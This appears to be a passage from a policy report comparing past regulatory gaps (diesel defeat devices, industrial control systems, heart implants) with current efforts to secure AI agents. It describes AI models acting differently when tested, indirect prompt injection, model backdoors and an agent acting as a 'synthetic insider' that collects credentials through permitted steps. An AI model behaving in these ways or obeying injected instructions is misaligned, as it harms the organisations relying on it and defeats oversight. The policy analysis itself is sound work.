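Volkswagen's software behaved differently in tests because people designed it to deceive regulators. The case is strong evidence that a fixed, published test can be beaten, but it is not evidence of intent in other systems, including AI models that recognise evaluations. Even among cars, higher emissions on the road than in the test do not prove fraud. The EPA Office of Inspector General notes that an illegal defeat device can result from a poor design decision or a misunderstanding of how an engine's parts interact. Manufacturers can also tune a car to the test without breaking any rule, and some driving strains the emission controls more than any laboratory test does.

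A regulator can look for a gap between a product's behaviour inside and outside a test without settling what caused it. The West Virginia team had no access to Volkswagen's software and knew nothing about its engineers' motives. They measured the same cars in two settings and found that the results did not match. Anyone who relies on a test before approving a product needs to ask whether the tested system can behave differently when it is not being tested.

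## Office security rules applied to industrial and medical equipment

Companies and officials applied office IT security rules to power stations, pipelines and heart implants. These rules protected information but did not address the new danger that a computer could injure someone. Emissions regulators, by contrast, measured the right harm under the wrong conditions. The office security case is the closest precedent for AI because the rules being extended were themselves IT security rules.

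### What IT security protects

IT security protects three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, integrity means that nobody can change it without authority, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. These properties cover most of what can go wrong with a payroll. A stranger who reads the salaries breaches confidentiality, one who changes them breaches integrity, and a crash on payday is a loss of availability.

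An industrial control system is a network of computers that runs physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. It can cause a disaster without any breach of security. In December 2005 the Taum Sauk hydroelectric reservoir in Missouri failed and released a billion gallons of water. *Guide to Industrial Control Systems (ICS) Security* (Stouffer, Falco and Scarfone, 2011), published by the American standards agency NIST, lists the failure as a control-system incident and gives a working theory that the pumps kept running after the reservoir was full. Gauges at the dam gave different readings from those at the distant plant that operated it. On that account, nobody had stolen data or tampered with a command.

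Protecting information also protects people from many attacks. In 2000, after an Australian local government turned him down for a job, a man used a radio transmitter to interfere with its sewage pumps and released about 264,000 gallons of raw sewage into rivers and parks. He had to breach the system's integrity, so better access controls would have helped. Rules that protect confidentiality, integrity and availability address much of the physical harm that intruders cause, but little of the harm from faulty equipment or mistakes by authorised people.

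According to Stouffer and colleagues, control-system security usually puts availability first and confidentiality last, the reverse of the usual office order. This suits a power station better, but it still omits safety. For example, a pump that will not stop counts as fully available even if it is dangerous to leave running.

### When a security measure is the hazard

Many office systems lock an account after several wrong passwords. Someone trying to guess a password has to give up, and an employee who mistypes one loses a few minutes calling the help desk. The lockout causes little disruption because the employee's work can wait.

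A control room may not be able to wait for a locked account to be reset. Suppose pressure is rising in a vessel and the operator has to log in to open a valve. Under stress, the operator mistypes the password several times and the account locks. The lock has worked as designed, but it has shut out the one person who could have stopped the accident. Stouffer and colleagues therefore advise caution with passwords on the consoles of critical processes, and recommend strict physical security instead where a password could be dangerous. A guard at the door can check the operator's identity at the start of the shift, when a delay does no harm.

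The rule to install security updates promptly has a similar problem. An office can install an update and restart its computers overnight, but a refinery may have to schedule a shutdown weeks ahead. The vendor and the plant also need to test the update first, because it can stop the control software from working properly. Control equipment often stays in use for 15 to 20 years, so it can outlast the vendor's support for its operating system and stop receiving updates.

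Even looking for security problems can cause damage. Someone sent a routine query to every device on a network that controlled three-metre robot arms, and an arm that had been on standby swung 180 degrees. The same kind of query froze a system in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. Consultants testing a gas utility's office network strayed into its control system and locked it up, so the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

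### The worm at Davis-Besse

A missing security measure can do as much damage. On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and flooded its network with traffic. At 4.50 that afternoon operators lost a display of safety readings, and 23 minutes later they lost the plant's process computer. The display was out for nearly five hours and the computer for just over six, according to a notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors (NRC (2003)).

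The worm did not affect the systems that control and protect the reactor. The plant had been shut since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the reactor's head, and the display's analogue backup kept working, as OODA Loop (2003) reported.

FirstEnergy, which ran the plant, had a firewall that would have blocked Slammer, but a consultant's data line bypassed it. The NRC had alerted plants to such connections in a February 2002 order. FirstEnergy's IT staff handled the order and did not tell the engineers who looked after the plant's computers. Those engineers also hadn't heard of the patch Microsoft released 199 days before the infection.

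Nobody at Davis-Besse had decided to delay the patch for the safety of the plant. FirstEnergy's repairs were also all ordinary office measures: it installed the patch, put a firewall between the plant and office networks, listed its outside connections and set up a routine for reviewing updates. The case is good evidence for extending IT-security rules, since the standard precautions would have prevented the infection.

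But the case also showed disagreement over what counted as safety equipment. Operators use the two lost systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, yet an NRC spokesman told CBS News that they were not formally safety equipment, and to an IT department they were ordinary computers. The NRC's August 2003 notice suggested precautions but did not require plants to do anything.

### Mandatory rules for the power grid

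That same month, without any attack, alarm software failed in the control centre of FirstEnergy's electricity network. Operators did not realise how badly the grid was deteriorating, and the resulting blackout shut down 508 generating units in the north-eastern United States and Canada.

The electricity industry adopted a voluntary security standard in 2003 through its reliability body, NERC. In 2005 Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, the power to approve mandatory standards, as FERC's *Cyber and Grid Security* explains. According to a timeline from the Texas grid operator, ERCOT (2008), the industry took almost three years to draft and approve a permanent standard after a formal request on 2 May 2003. NERC sent it to FERC in August 2006, and FERC took another 17 months to approve it.

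In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only digital commands, in a test called Aurora for the Department of Homeland Security. CNN broadcast the video that September. Unlike the Davis-Besse incident, in which operators lost information about a machine, the test destroyed a machine, which nobody can restore from a backup as they would a damaged file.

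FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008) approved eight standards, which took effect on 7 April 2008 with a three-year phase-in. Companies had to identify their critical equipment, control access to it, train staff, report security incidents and plan for recovery. NERC described the aim as protecting the grid from "malicious cyber attacks". That aim did not cover the 2003 alarm failure, which contributed to a far larger loss than Slammer did.

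FERC also found the industry's draft too permissive. It ordered NERC to remove wording that let companies rely on "reasonable business judgment" or accept a risk. Companies tend to consider their own losses first, but a blackout can spread to their neighbours. FERC kept an exception for technically infeasible measures but wanted strict conditions on its use. Old control equipment probably needed this exception. FERC also required outside review of each company's list of critical assets, because most of the rules would not have applied to anything a company left off.

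### Stuxnet and a separate guide

Stuxnet, a worm that became publicly known in July 2010, spread widely but acted only on control systems set up for particular industrial processes. Investigators linked it to damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Someone had been willing to build a weapon that used software to destroy machinery, which the Idaho engineers had shown was possible.

NIST published its guide to industrial control systems eleven months later. In a table, Stouffer and colleagues compared the priorities for control systems and office systems. Human safety came first for control systems, followed by protection of the process, while data confidentiality and integrity came first for office systems.

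They also differed from the grid standards on where the danger came from. They thought targeted attacks could do the most damage but were the rarest kind of incident, and that accidents and disgruntled insiders were more likely to cause trouble. The evidence was thin, since the database they used had logged only 119 incidents by June 2006, 13 of them hoaxes or unlikely to have happened. The number of recorded incidents rose sharply from about 2001, but they could not tell whether incidents had become more common or people had become better at noticing them.

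The guide had limited legal force. NIST wrote it for federal agencies, and it was voluntary for private companies, which own about 90 per cent of American critical infrastructure.

### Heart implants

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart and shocks it when its rhythm becomes dangerous. Doctors adjust the device by radio, which spares the patient another operation. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues tested a model that had reached the American market in 2003. Using radio equipment a few centimetres from a device outside the body, they could read the patient's details, change the treatment settings and trigger a shock.

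If a patient collapses far from home, an emergency doctor who needs to change the device's settings will not know the password that an office security manager would probably have suggested. The locked control room posed the same problem, but the doctor has less time. One of the team's own proposals was an alarm that sounds when someone contacts the device. It draws its power from the incoming radio signal, so it does not drain the battery. The alarm alerts the patient but does not block access.

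The FDA issued guidance in October 2014 on the security information that makers should include when they apply to sell a medical device. The guidance used the five headings of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and added that security measures should not unreasonably hinder access in an emergency. Like other FDA guidance, it was not binding.

In August 2017 the FDA approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers sold by Abbott. Experience with earlier updates suggested a 0.003 per cent chance that the update would make a pacemaker stop working altogether. At that rate, updating every pacemaker would have disabled about 14 of them, and nobody had yet reported any patient harmed through the security flaw. The FDA advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors. Losing 14 of 465,000 computers to an update would be an excellent result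 for an office network, but whether the pacemaker update was worth the risk depended on how likely an attack was, which nobody knew.

Congress made device security compulsory in a law that took effect on 29 March 2023. A company that applies to sell a new "cyber device", including by the 510(k) route, must now have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, provide updates and list the device's software components. One condition for being a cyber device is the ability to connect to the internet. Read narrowly, that condition might have excluded the short-range defibrillator of 2008, but in guidance of June 2025 the FDA interpreted it broadly enough to include radio and even magnetic links.

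### How long the gaps lasted

| Product | Exposure period | Months | First warning | Warned months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked control systems (US power grid) | Late 1990s to 7 April 2008 | about 100 to 135 | Press report on Davis-Besse, August 2003 | 55 |
| Heart implants adjustable by radio (US) | 2003 or earlier to 29 March 2023 | at least 230 | Defibrillator study, March 2008 | 180 |

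The first count begins in the late 1990s because Stouffer and colleagues say design changes in those years exposed control systems to new kinds of threat. Which warning to count from is debatable. The 2003 report quoted an expert on the specific weakness, the growing links between plant and office networks. But in October 1997 a presidential commission had already warned about attacks on control systems, and counting from then would put nearly the whole period after a warning.

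The end date applies only to the grid. The 2008 standards exempted facilities regulated by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so they would not have covered the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The NRC issued its own security rule for nuclear plants in 2009.

For heart implants, 180 months passed between the warning and the law that made security compulsory, 78 of them before the FDA's 2014 guidance. Here too the count could start earlier, because the FDA published advice in 2005 on security updates for networked devices. The law also left a gap, since it applies to new applications and not to implants already inside patients. But the delay does not seem to have led to many injuries. Makers and regulators have reported no patient hurt by a deliberate attack on a heart implant, though a doctor investigating a sudden death might not think to look for an attack.

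### What carried over

Stouffer and colleagues found that most of the controls in SP 800-53, NIST's general security catalogue for federal computer systems, applied to industrial equipment as written. Several needed extra guidance, for example on when a plant should replace a password with a locked room. Ordinary computers in a control room, such as engineers' workstations, could have much the same protection as office machines, but the specialised controllers needed more care.

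Discarding office security rules would have been wasteful. Control engineers had little training in security, and many did not know how exposed their systems were. At one energy company, most business unit managers believed their control systems were not connected to the corporate network, but an audit found that most were. An inventory of connections, a routine office security measure, would have corrected the managers' mistake.

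NIST has kept adapting the catalogue instead of replacing it. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) covers any programmable system that interacts with the physical environment, and lists safety among the needs that security must respect. It includes an overlay, which is a version of the general catalogue adjusted for such equipment. NIST has since adopted the same method for AI. Vytautas Butrimas, an industrial security specialist, called the newer guide a step forward but complained that its summary still listed confidentiality, integrity and availability, according to Industrial Cyber's *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity*. The summary's wording matters because a manager with a limited budget is likely to spend it on whatever the list puts first. Butrimas also worried that companies would put a security chief trained in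 computers in charge of the work.

NIST began another revision in January 2026, and its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes new or expanded guidance on using AI in these settings. FERC also approved another grid standard in August, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*.

Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that FERC's staff found most of what companies had in place met the rules. The staff also found AI tools increasingly embedded in regulated networks and generally under control, though companies managed the tools' access differently. Several generating companies had each rated themselves low-impact, although an affiliate or outside firm controlled their plants from a single point that deserved a higher rating. Each company had looked only at its own share of the risk, which resembles the problem with AIG's regulators.

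Both regimes now take account of physical injury, but as an addition to a list that other people had drawn up for data. Under the original list, Taum Sauk's operators could have reported that every file was confidential, every command authentic and every pump available, even as a billion gallons of water ran downhill. Anyone who applies an existing security catalogue to a new kind of machine should therefore first check which harms it leaves out.

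## How long the gaps lasted and how far the comparison can be trusted

Regulators took years to add physical injury to security rules written for data, and delays that long are ordinary. The table lists the power grid and heart implants alongside the ten earlier cases. Periods are in months, and a plus sign marks a minimum, used when the start date is uncertain or the gap is still open.

| Product | Old category | Missed risk | Exposure | Warned | What closed the gap | Serious harm |
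|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet telephony | Telephone or information service | Misdirected 911 calls | 44 | 33 | Agency order after failed calls | Yes |
| Therac-25 | Device similar to older ones | Software errors without interlocks | 52 | 20 | Agency demand after six overdoses | Yes |
| ASR hip | Device similar to older ones | Early failure, metal debris | 129 | 92 | Agency order after recall | Yes |
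| 737 MAX | Update of a certified aircraft | Software forcing the nose down | 43 | 26 | New statute after two crashes | Yes |
| Nanoscale chemicals | Chemicals already listed | Toxicity that depends on size | 156+ | 156 | Agency rule, through foresight | None proven |
| Engineered plants without pest DNA | Plant pests | Weeds that are hard to kill | 164+ | 164+ | Still open | None recorded |
| Credit default swaps | Outside insurance, futures and securities law | Seller unable to pay | 218–230 | 218–226 | New statute after a financial crisis | Yes |
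| Partly automated cars | Certified car, licensed driver | Inattentive drivers | 69 | 46 | Agency reporting order after crashes | Yes |
| Diesel cars (US) | Cars that pass a fixed test | Software that recognises the test | 69–81 | 69–81 | New agency tests after an independent study | Yes |
| Diesel cars (EU) | Cars that pass a fixed test | High emissions on the road | 200+ | 68–80 | New road test | Yes |
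| Power grid controls | Office computers | Damage to machinery | 100–135 | 55 | New statute and standards | None from an attack |
| Heart implants | Devices without security rules | Tampering by radio | 230+ | 180 | New statute, through foresight | None reported |

The exposure periods run from 43 months to at least 230. Their median is about 123 months, a little over ten years, using the midpoint of each range. The warned periods run from 20 months to more than 200, with a median of about 75. Roughly three-quarters of the months in the table came after somebody had pointed out the risk.

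Serious harm seems to make gaps close sooner. The eight gaps that led to deaths, injuries, heavy pollution or large losses lasted a median of about 72 months, compared with about 160 for the other four. But four is a very small number of cases, and some of those gaps may have stayed open because they did little damage. Still, the regulators who acted before a disaster acted slowly, and no court closed any of the twelve gaps.

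### How the dates change the result

The 52-month gap for the Therac-25 ends with a fix to one company's machines, and a rule for every manufacturer came much later. The FDA's 1978 manufacturing rules covered how companies built, packed, stored and installed devices, but not how they designed them. According to FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996), design faults caused about 44 per cent of the quality problems that led to voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. A separate study attributed over 90 per cent of software failures to design faults, generally because the maker had not validated the program before production.

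Congress gave the FDA authority over design in November 1990, and the new rule took effect on 1 June 1997. Counted to that date, the Therac-25's exposure period is 170 months, more than three times as long. The FDA waited another year to enforce the design requirements against companies that were taking reasonable steps to comply, so a stricter count might be 182 months.

Similar choices affect most of the cases. The next table shows what they do to the medians.

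| Choice of dates | Median in months |
|---|---|
| Exposure, as in the first table | about 123 |
| Exposure, if the hip and the 737 MAX count only until they left service | about 96 |
| Exposure, if the Therac-25, swaps and automated cars count to their later end dates | about 143 |
| Warned, as in the first table | about 75 |
| Warned, using the latest plausible warnings | about 65 |
| Warned, using the earliest plausible warnings | about 117 |

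The median exposure period stays between 8 and 12 years. The warned period is less stable because it depends on how specific a warning must be to count.

### Five questions to ask about AI

How each gap arose is probably a better guide to AI than how long it lasted. The earlier cases suggest five questions to ask before extending a rule to a model or an agent.

1. Which of the older evidence depended on a feature that has since changed? A model's good record as a chatbot is weak evidence about the same model with access to a bank account.
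2. Does the trigger still track the hazard? A rule that applies only when a company sells a model would miss one that the company uses internally.
3. Who is responsible for the whole risk? One company may build an agent, a second connect it to tools and a third put it to work.
4. Can the system behave differently when nobody is testing it?
5. Which harms do the old rules leave out?

### A sample of failures

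Most of these cases drew attention because something went wrong, and the rest because critics expected it to. They can show how long a gap lasts once it exists, but not how often extending a rule creates one, because the table doesn't include the total number of times regulators extended old rules to new products.

Researchers also tend to overlook gaps that officials close within weeks, because these lead to few hearings or lawsuits. Missing them makes the median too high. Gaps that are still open lower it, because their full length isn't known yet.

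Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, observed that researchers had largely picked earlier case studies for advanced AI by intuition, and tried to choose cases more systematically. They scored American federal agencies on five measures: how many binding words such as "shall" and "must" their rules contain, what share of their staff hold doctorates, how heavily they fine large companies, how often their rules use terms for assessing risk, and how often their rules use terms for assessing uncertainty. They dropped a sixth measure, attention to unlikely disasters, because they could not get valid results. This omission is unfortunate because much of the argument about advanced AI concerns such risks.

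This method finds agencies that regulate intensively, but it does not produce a fair sample of successes and failures, so it cannot supply the missing rate. It does help test whether the gaps arose because the regulators were weak. Eight of the twelve gaps involved agencies that Anderson-Samways and colleagues place in their top 5 per cent: the EPA, FDA, FCC, FAA, SEC and CFTC. Active, expert agencies can evidently leave gaps too. However, the scores are rough, and three of the five experts interviewed for the study warned that counting words in regulations may not capture what an agency does day to day.

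Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, instead examined regimes that nobody had singled out as failures. They studied British regulation of medicines, financial services and carbon emissions, which people often compare with AI in policy debates, and concluded that British regimes "emerged over time in response to growing harm". Because this sample was chosen differently, the pattern is less likely to be an accident of selection, though medicine and finance have had many disasters too. Davies and Smakman want governments to set up authorities for AI before the harm grows and adjust those authorities' powers as evidence comes in.

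Some extensions have worked. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that courts have used ordinary professional standards to punish lawyers who filed briefs containing material that AI had invented. Italy's data protection authority used general privacy law to block ChatGPT about four months after its launch. In both cases the old rule already covered the harm, so officials only had to recognise it in a new setting. Carbon nanotubes came under American chemicals law more by luck, because their molecules were new.

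### The case for existing law

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez bases his confidence in existing law on a review he described for Brookings, which identified 50 existing or future gaps that AI causes in American regulation. Only six were novel. In 21 it was unclear how to classify the technology, in 13 a rule covered too much or too little, and in ten AI made a rule obsolete. But this count gives every gap the same weight, and uncertainty about classification can be serious, as it was for people who dialled 911 over the internet. His examples include self-driving cars and software that reads X-rays, but not general-purpose agents.

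Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, goes further in *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article. It argues that legislatures should rarely write special rules for a new technology, mainly because they lack the necessary knowledge. A good rule for self-driving cars would require facts about sensors, local roads, weather and how much risk each person would accept for convenience. Much of that knowledge is scattered among millions of people, some of whom will not know their own preferences until they have to choose. A legislature cannot collect it all, so it bases the law on a guess. Large companies then help shape the rule, and slow procedures keep it in force after the technology has changed.

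A court waits for a real dispute, hears both sides and applies a general duty such as reasonable care. Even if nobody can find the error inside a neural network, a judge can presume carelessness when that kind of accident ordinarily happens only through carelessness. In litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated suddenly, a federal court let the claims go ahead although the plaintiff's expert could not identify the precise software bug. Courts could also hold AI companies liable without proof of fault. Dickinson wants innovation to proceed by default, with legal remedies once it causes harm.

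The twelve cases give this argument some support. Many of the gaps arose under narrow technical definitions of the kind Dickinson distrusts, such as a chemical's molecular identity or the presence of pest DNA. Congress also widened the swaps gap in 2000 by passing a special law. And the table would leave out any technology that courts had handled well, because no gap would have opened.

The Cato Institute makes a related case by pointing out that existing rules on fraud, discrimination and financial services apply whatever tool a company uses. In 2023 Rohit Chopra, who then ran the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Cato accepts that some old rules will fit AI badly and that agencies may stretch others too far. It suggests regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try a product for a limited time under relaxed or alternative rules.

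### The red flag laws

Special rules can also do damage. AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) describes Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required somebody with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-powered vehicle on the road, limiting vehicles to walking pace. Parliament did not repeal the requirement until 1896. Vermont passed a similar law in 1894 and dropped it after two years.

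Britain's rule lasted 31 years, longer than any exposure period in the table. According to AEI, it deprived people of faster travel and guarded against a danger that was greater with horses, which can bolt. AEI says the rule also kept other road users from learning how fast the vehicles could go, so more people were hurt once it was gone. AEI gives no figures for those injuries, but its broader point is sound. An exposure period reflects only the harm of regulating too little. A fair comparison would also count the months a needless rule held back something useful.

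AEI's locomotive example is awkward for defenders of old law, though, because AEI says lawmakers treated a locomotive like an unruly horse. Its other example is European broadband, where it argues that rules suited to telephone monopolies deterred companies from building rival networks. Both examples are warnings against extending old rules carelessly as much as against passing new laws.

### When a remedy comes too late

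Existing law is probably good enough for much of the fraud, defamation and discrimination that people commit with AI. Victims can often tell that somebody has wronged them, and a court can order compensation. The case for relying on existing law is weaker where harm is hard to trace, as with diesel fumes, or too large for the defendant to pay for, as with AIG's swaps. It is weakest where harm cannot be reversed. Once strangers have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, the company cannot recall them as it could a faulty product.

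Dickinson suggests private insurance for people injured by AI when no one can be proven at fault. Insurance works well for car accidents because they mostly happen independently of one another. A widely used model could cause losses for many policyholders at once, which insurance handles badly.

Courts can also be slow to stop a danger that somebody has already brought to them. Leveson and Turner report that the first known Therac-25 victim sued the manufacturer, AECL, and the hospital in October 1985. Four of the six overdoses came after that. In a suit over one of the accidents, the parties settled before the lawyers could question the programmer. Court documents did help Leveson and Turner reconstruct what had happened, so engineers learned something from the litigation, but only years after the patients had been harmed.

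Two of Dickinson's own examples support the same conclusion. Judges applied ordinary negligence law to early lifts, but special statutes soon required safety clutches and automatic doors as well, so the courts alone did not make lifts safe. In the other example, federal courts disagreed for decades about whether people broke the American computer fraud statute by misusing a computer system they had permission to enter. The Supreme Court settled the question only in 2021, by six votes to three. Dickinson fairly blames the statute for ageing badly, but the delay is also a drawback of relying on judges to adapt the law.

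The median exposure period, about ten years, is a long time in AI. A gap that opened when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and lasted that long would close in early 2033. In the first four years, the industry went from chatbots that answered questions to agents that carry out long tasks. Those four years are already longer than the whole exposure period for internet telephony or the 737 MAX. Dickinson can reply that rapid change makes written rules worse, because they are out of date by the time they take effect. This is a good objection to detailed rules.

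That objection is weaker against general duties that apply before anyone is hurt, because a regulator can evidently impose them without fixing the details of a technology in law. The FDA's 1996 rule required manufacturers to write procedures for controlling how they designed their devices, suited to their own products and to the current state of the art, but did not tell them how to make any particular device. The FDA also made clear that patients could still sue under state law, so courts could continue to develop the law case by case. The rule did not guarantee safety, since the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR hip eight years after the rule took effect.

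## What IT-security frameworks assume and how they have been extended to AI

IT-security frameworks, like the FDA's 1996 rule on device design, leave the details to the organisations that use them. They list results to achieve and measures that can achieve them, and each organisation picks the measures that suit its systems. This flexibility helped the frameworks spread from offices to power stations, and officials are now extending them to AI agents.

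### How a framework works in practice

Suppose a charity keeps 200,000 donor records in a database. Its staff first list what needs protecting, such as the database, the server, the laptops and every account that can open the records. They then write a threat model, a statement of who might attack these things, how and why. They might worry about a criminal who steals a password, or an employee who leaves with the donor list. They use the threat model to choose controls, such as backups and limits on who can delete records. After that, they watch for signs of trouble and follow a prepared plan when something goes wrong.

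NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, from 2024, covers this cycle under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It describes outcomes and mostly leaves open how to achieve them. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of more than a thousand controls and refinements, lists specific measures. Federal agencies must draw on it, and anyone else may use it. ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard, relies on audits. An organisation assesses its risks, compares its measures with a list of 93 controls and justifies any controls it leaves out. It can then pay an outside auditor to certify the result.

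Two other tools deal with narrower parts of the cycle. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), usually called SP 800-61, is the standard American guide to handling incidents. The CVE catalogue, which the American non-profit MITRE started in 1999, gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. The flaw that let the Slammer worm into the Davis-Besse plant is CVE-2002-0649. An engineer can use that number to look up which versions of a program have the flaw, check whether the plant runs one of them, and find the patch that repairs it.

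### What each step takes for granted

Security controls based on a list of assets protect only what is on the list, and staff can now start using an AI tool in a web browser without telling anyone. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, checked five frameworks, including the Cybersecurity Framework and ISO/IEC 27001, against ten ways AI can undermine security in government. They found that none dealt with unapproved AI tools in enough detail to be useful, and that such tools do not appear on standard asset registers. Their ratings need some care because they come from the researchers' own reading of the texts, and the paper credits NIST's AI risk framework with an "Explain function" that it doesn't have.

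The threat model usually assumes a human adversary, either outside or inside the organization. Anthropic (2026) pointed out in a filing to NIST that all seven examples of incidents in SP 800-61 begin with "an attacker". NIST also wrote SP 800-53 to address human error, natural disasters and equipment failure, so that catalogue has some relevance to an agent's mistakes. But controls on human error rely on training people and on people working fairly slowly, and an agent can make the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

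Controls on software also assume that somebody has specified what the software does. If a payroll program has permission to delete old payslips, its code determines when it deletes one, and a tester can check the code against the specification. An AI agent instead works out its own steps from a request in ordinary language. Its permissions limit what it can do, but they are little help in predicting which permitted action it will choose.

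The patching step assumes that an engineer can locate the flaw. If a model misreads requests, a developer can retrain it or add a warning to its instructions, but neither works much like a patch. The fault isn't in a specific line of code, and a model that now handles one wording correctly may still misread another.

Finally, these frameworks mostly measure harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so they miss much of the harm caused by authorised use, such as the harm at Taum Sauk.

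### Overlays, profiles and new standards

NIST plans to adapt SP 800-53 to AI with overlays, as it did for industrial equipment. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five overlays, which cover AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the companies that develop AI. "Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence".

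Progress has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models in January 2026. In late October its page still listed no draft of either overlay for agents. The project also keeps the definition of harm used for office IT, since its stated focus is confidentiality, integrity and availability, whereas NIST's industrial guide had added safety.

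A second project, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), adapts the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing the parts of an AI system, using AI to defend networks, and resisting attackers who use AI. All three areas involve an attacker. The profile is a preliminary draft from December 2025, and NIST has apparently not issued a later version.

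In November 2026, NIST released a draft update of its guide to attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2026). The draft focuses on attacks against agents and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST's work on agents has so far gone furthest on risks that involve an adversary, where its existing methods are strongest.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management standard for organisations that develop or use AI. Auditors can certify compliance with it, as with ISO/IEC 27001. It requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect people and society, so it can cover harms unrelated to data security. But the organisation has to turn that requirement into actual tests, and one that does so carelessly could still be certified. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, complain that such rules assume someone can break "accuracy" or "fairness"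 down into something measurable, but offer little help in doing so. Their company sells AI audits, so they have an interest in making this point, though it seems right.

The British government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, with 13 principles covering a system's life from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body, issued it as a technical specification that April and later as a full European standard. Most of the principles adapt familiar security practices, such as tracking assets, securing suppliers and testing before release. The monitoring principle goes a little further, because it covers unexpected behaviour by the system as well as break-ins.

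### What NIST asked about agents, and what it heard

On 8 January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked the public how to secure AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) set aside the weaknesses that agents share with other software and named three kinds of risk that come from the model. An attacker may feed the model hostile data, somebody may have built a backdoor into it, or the model may cause trouble even if nobody has tampered with it, for instance by pursuing "misaligned objectives", meaning aims that differ from what its developer or user intends.

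NIST extended the threat model to the AI system itself by including that last risk, but it kept the existing definition of harm. The notice treats misaligned behaviour as a threat to confidentiality, availability or integrity. If the charity's agent promised a donor a refund that the charity could not afford, the promise would damage none of these. NIST did invite people to raise such cases by asking whether existing security practices might be inappropriate for agents in some ways.

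More than 80 substantive comments arrived in March. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a summary for the Technology Policy Institute, found that the most common position was to extend existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology were among those who wanted NIST to add agent-specific overlays and profiles to its frameworks. Trade associations generally asked for the guidance to stay voluntary, and one that represents app developers warned against writing it for companies with the resources of a large cloud provider.

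Most commenters thought agents differed from ordinary software because they combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, lasting memory and the ability to take many steps at machine speed. They broadly agreed that the greatest threat was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Some cited research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. Several firms therefore wanted at least one fixed check outside the model, such as a rule that blocks payments above a set amount regardless of the model's output.

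That consensus fits the old frameworks well, since prompt injection has an attacker, a victim and a point of entry. It may also reflect who commented. Many of the commenters sell agents or security products, and firms that already comply with SP 800-53 have good reason to prefer extending it to adopting something new. The number of comments shows what the industry would accept, but it is weak evidence about whether the frameworks fit.

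Critics of the frameworks also wanted them extended. Mallah (2026) wrote *NIST RFI Response* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. He accepted that NIST's frameworks give sound guidance on access, logging and suppliers, but described three gaps. The frameworks assume that the same input produces the same output. They do not settle whose instructions prevail when a user, a developer and another agent disagree. They also certify components one at a time, although a group of agents can behave in ways that no single agent would.

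Mallah also warned of a "synthetic insider", an agent that pursues the wrong aim from inside an organisation using legitimate access. It could gather data and credentials through individually permitted steps without triggering any rule. Security teams already plan for disloyal employees, so this naturally extends an existing threat model. But Mallah noted that an agent has no social life in which colleagues might notice something odd. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* likewise proposed ways to intervene when an agent with valid credentials strays from its authorised purpose.

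In *CEI Comments on NIST’s Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute quoted an earlier warning against forcing innovations into "ill-fitting categories". It preferred trials under relaxed rules and clearer permission under antitrust law for rival developers to share what they learn about safety.

NIST published its summary of the comments that spring as AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in it that commenters widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Whatever NIST writes next may have more influence than its voluntary status suggests. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and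 insurers to demand it.

### When nobody has broken in

An incident response plan helps only once someone decides that an incident has happened. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the official definition of an incident does not fit cases where an authorised AI agent causes harm. Anthropic set out the argument in detail.

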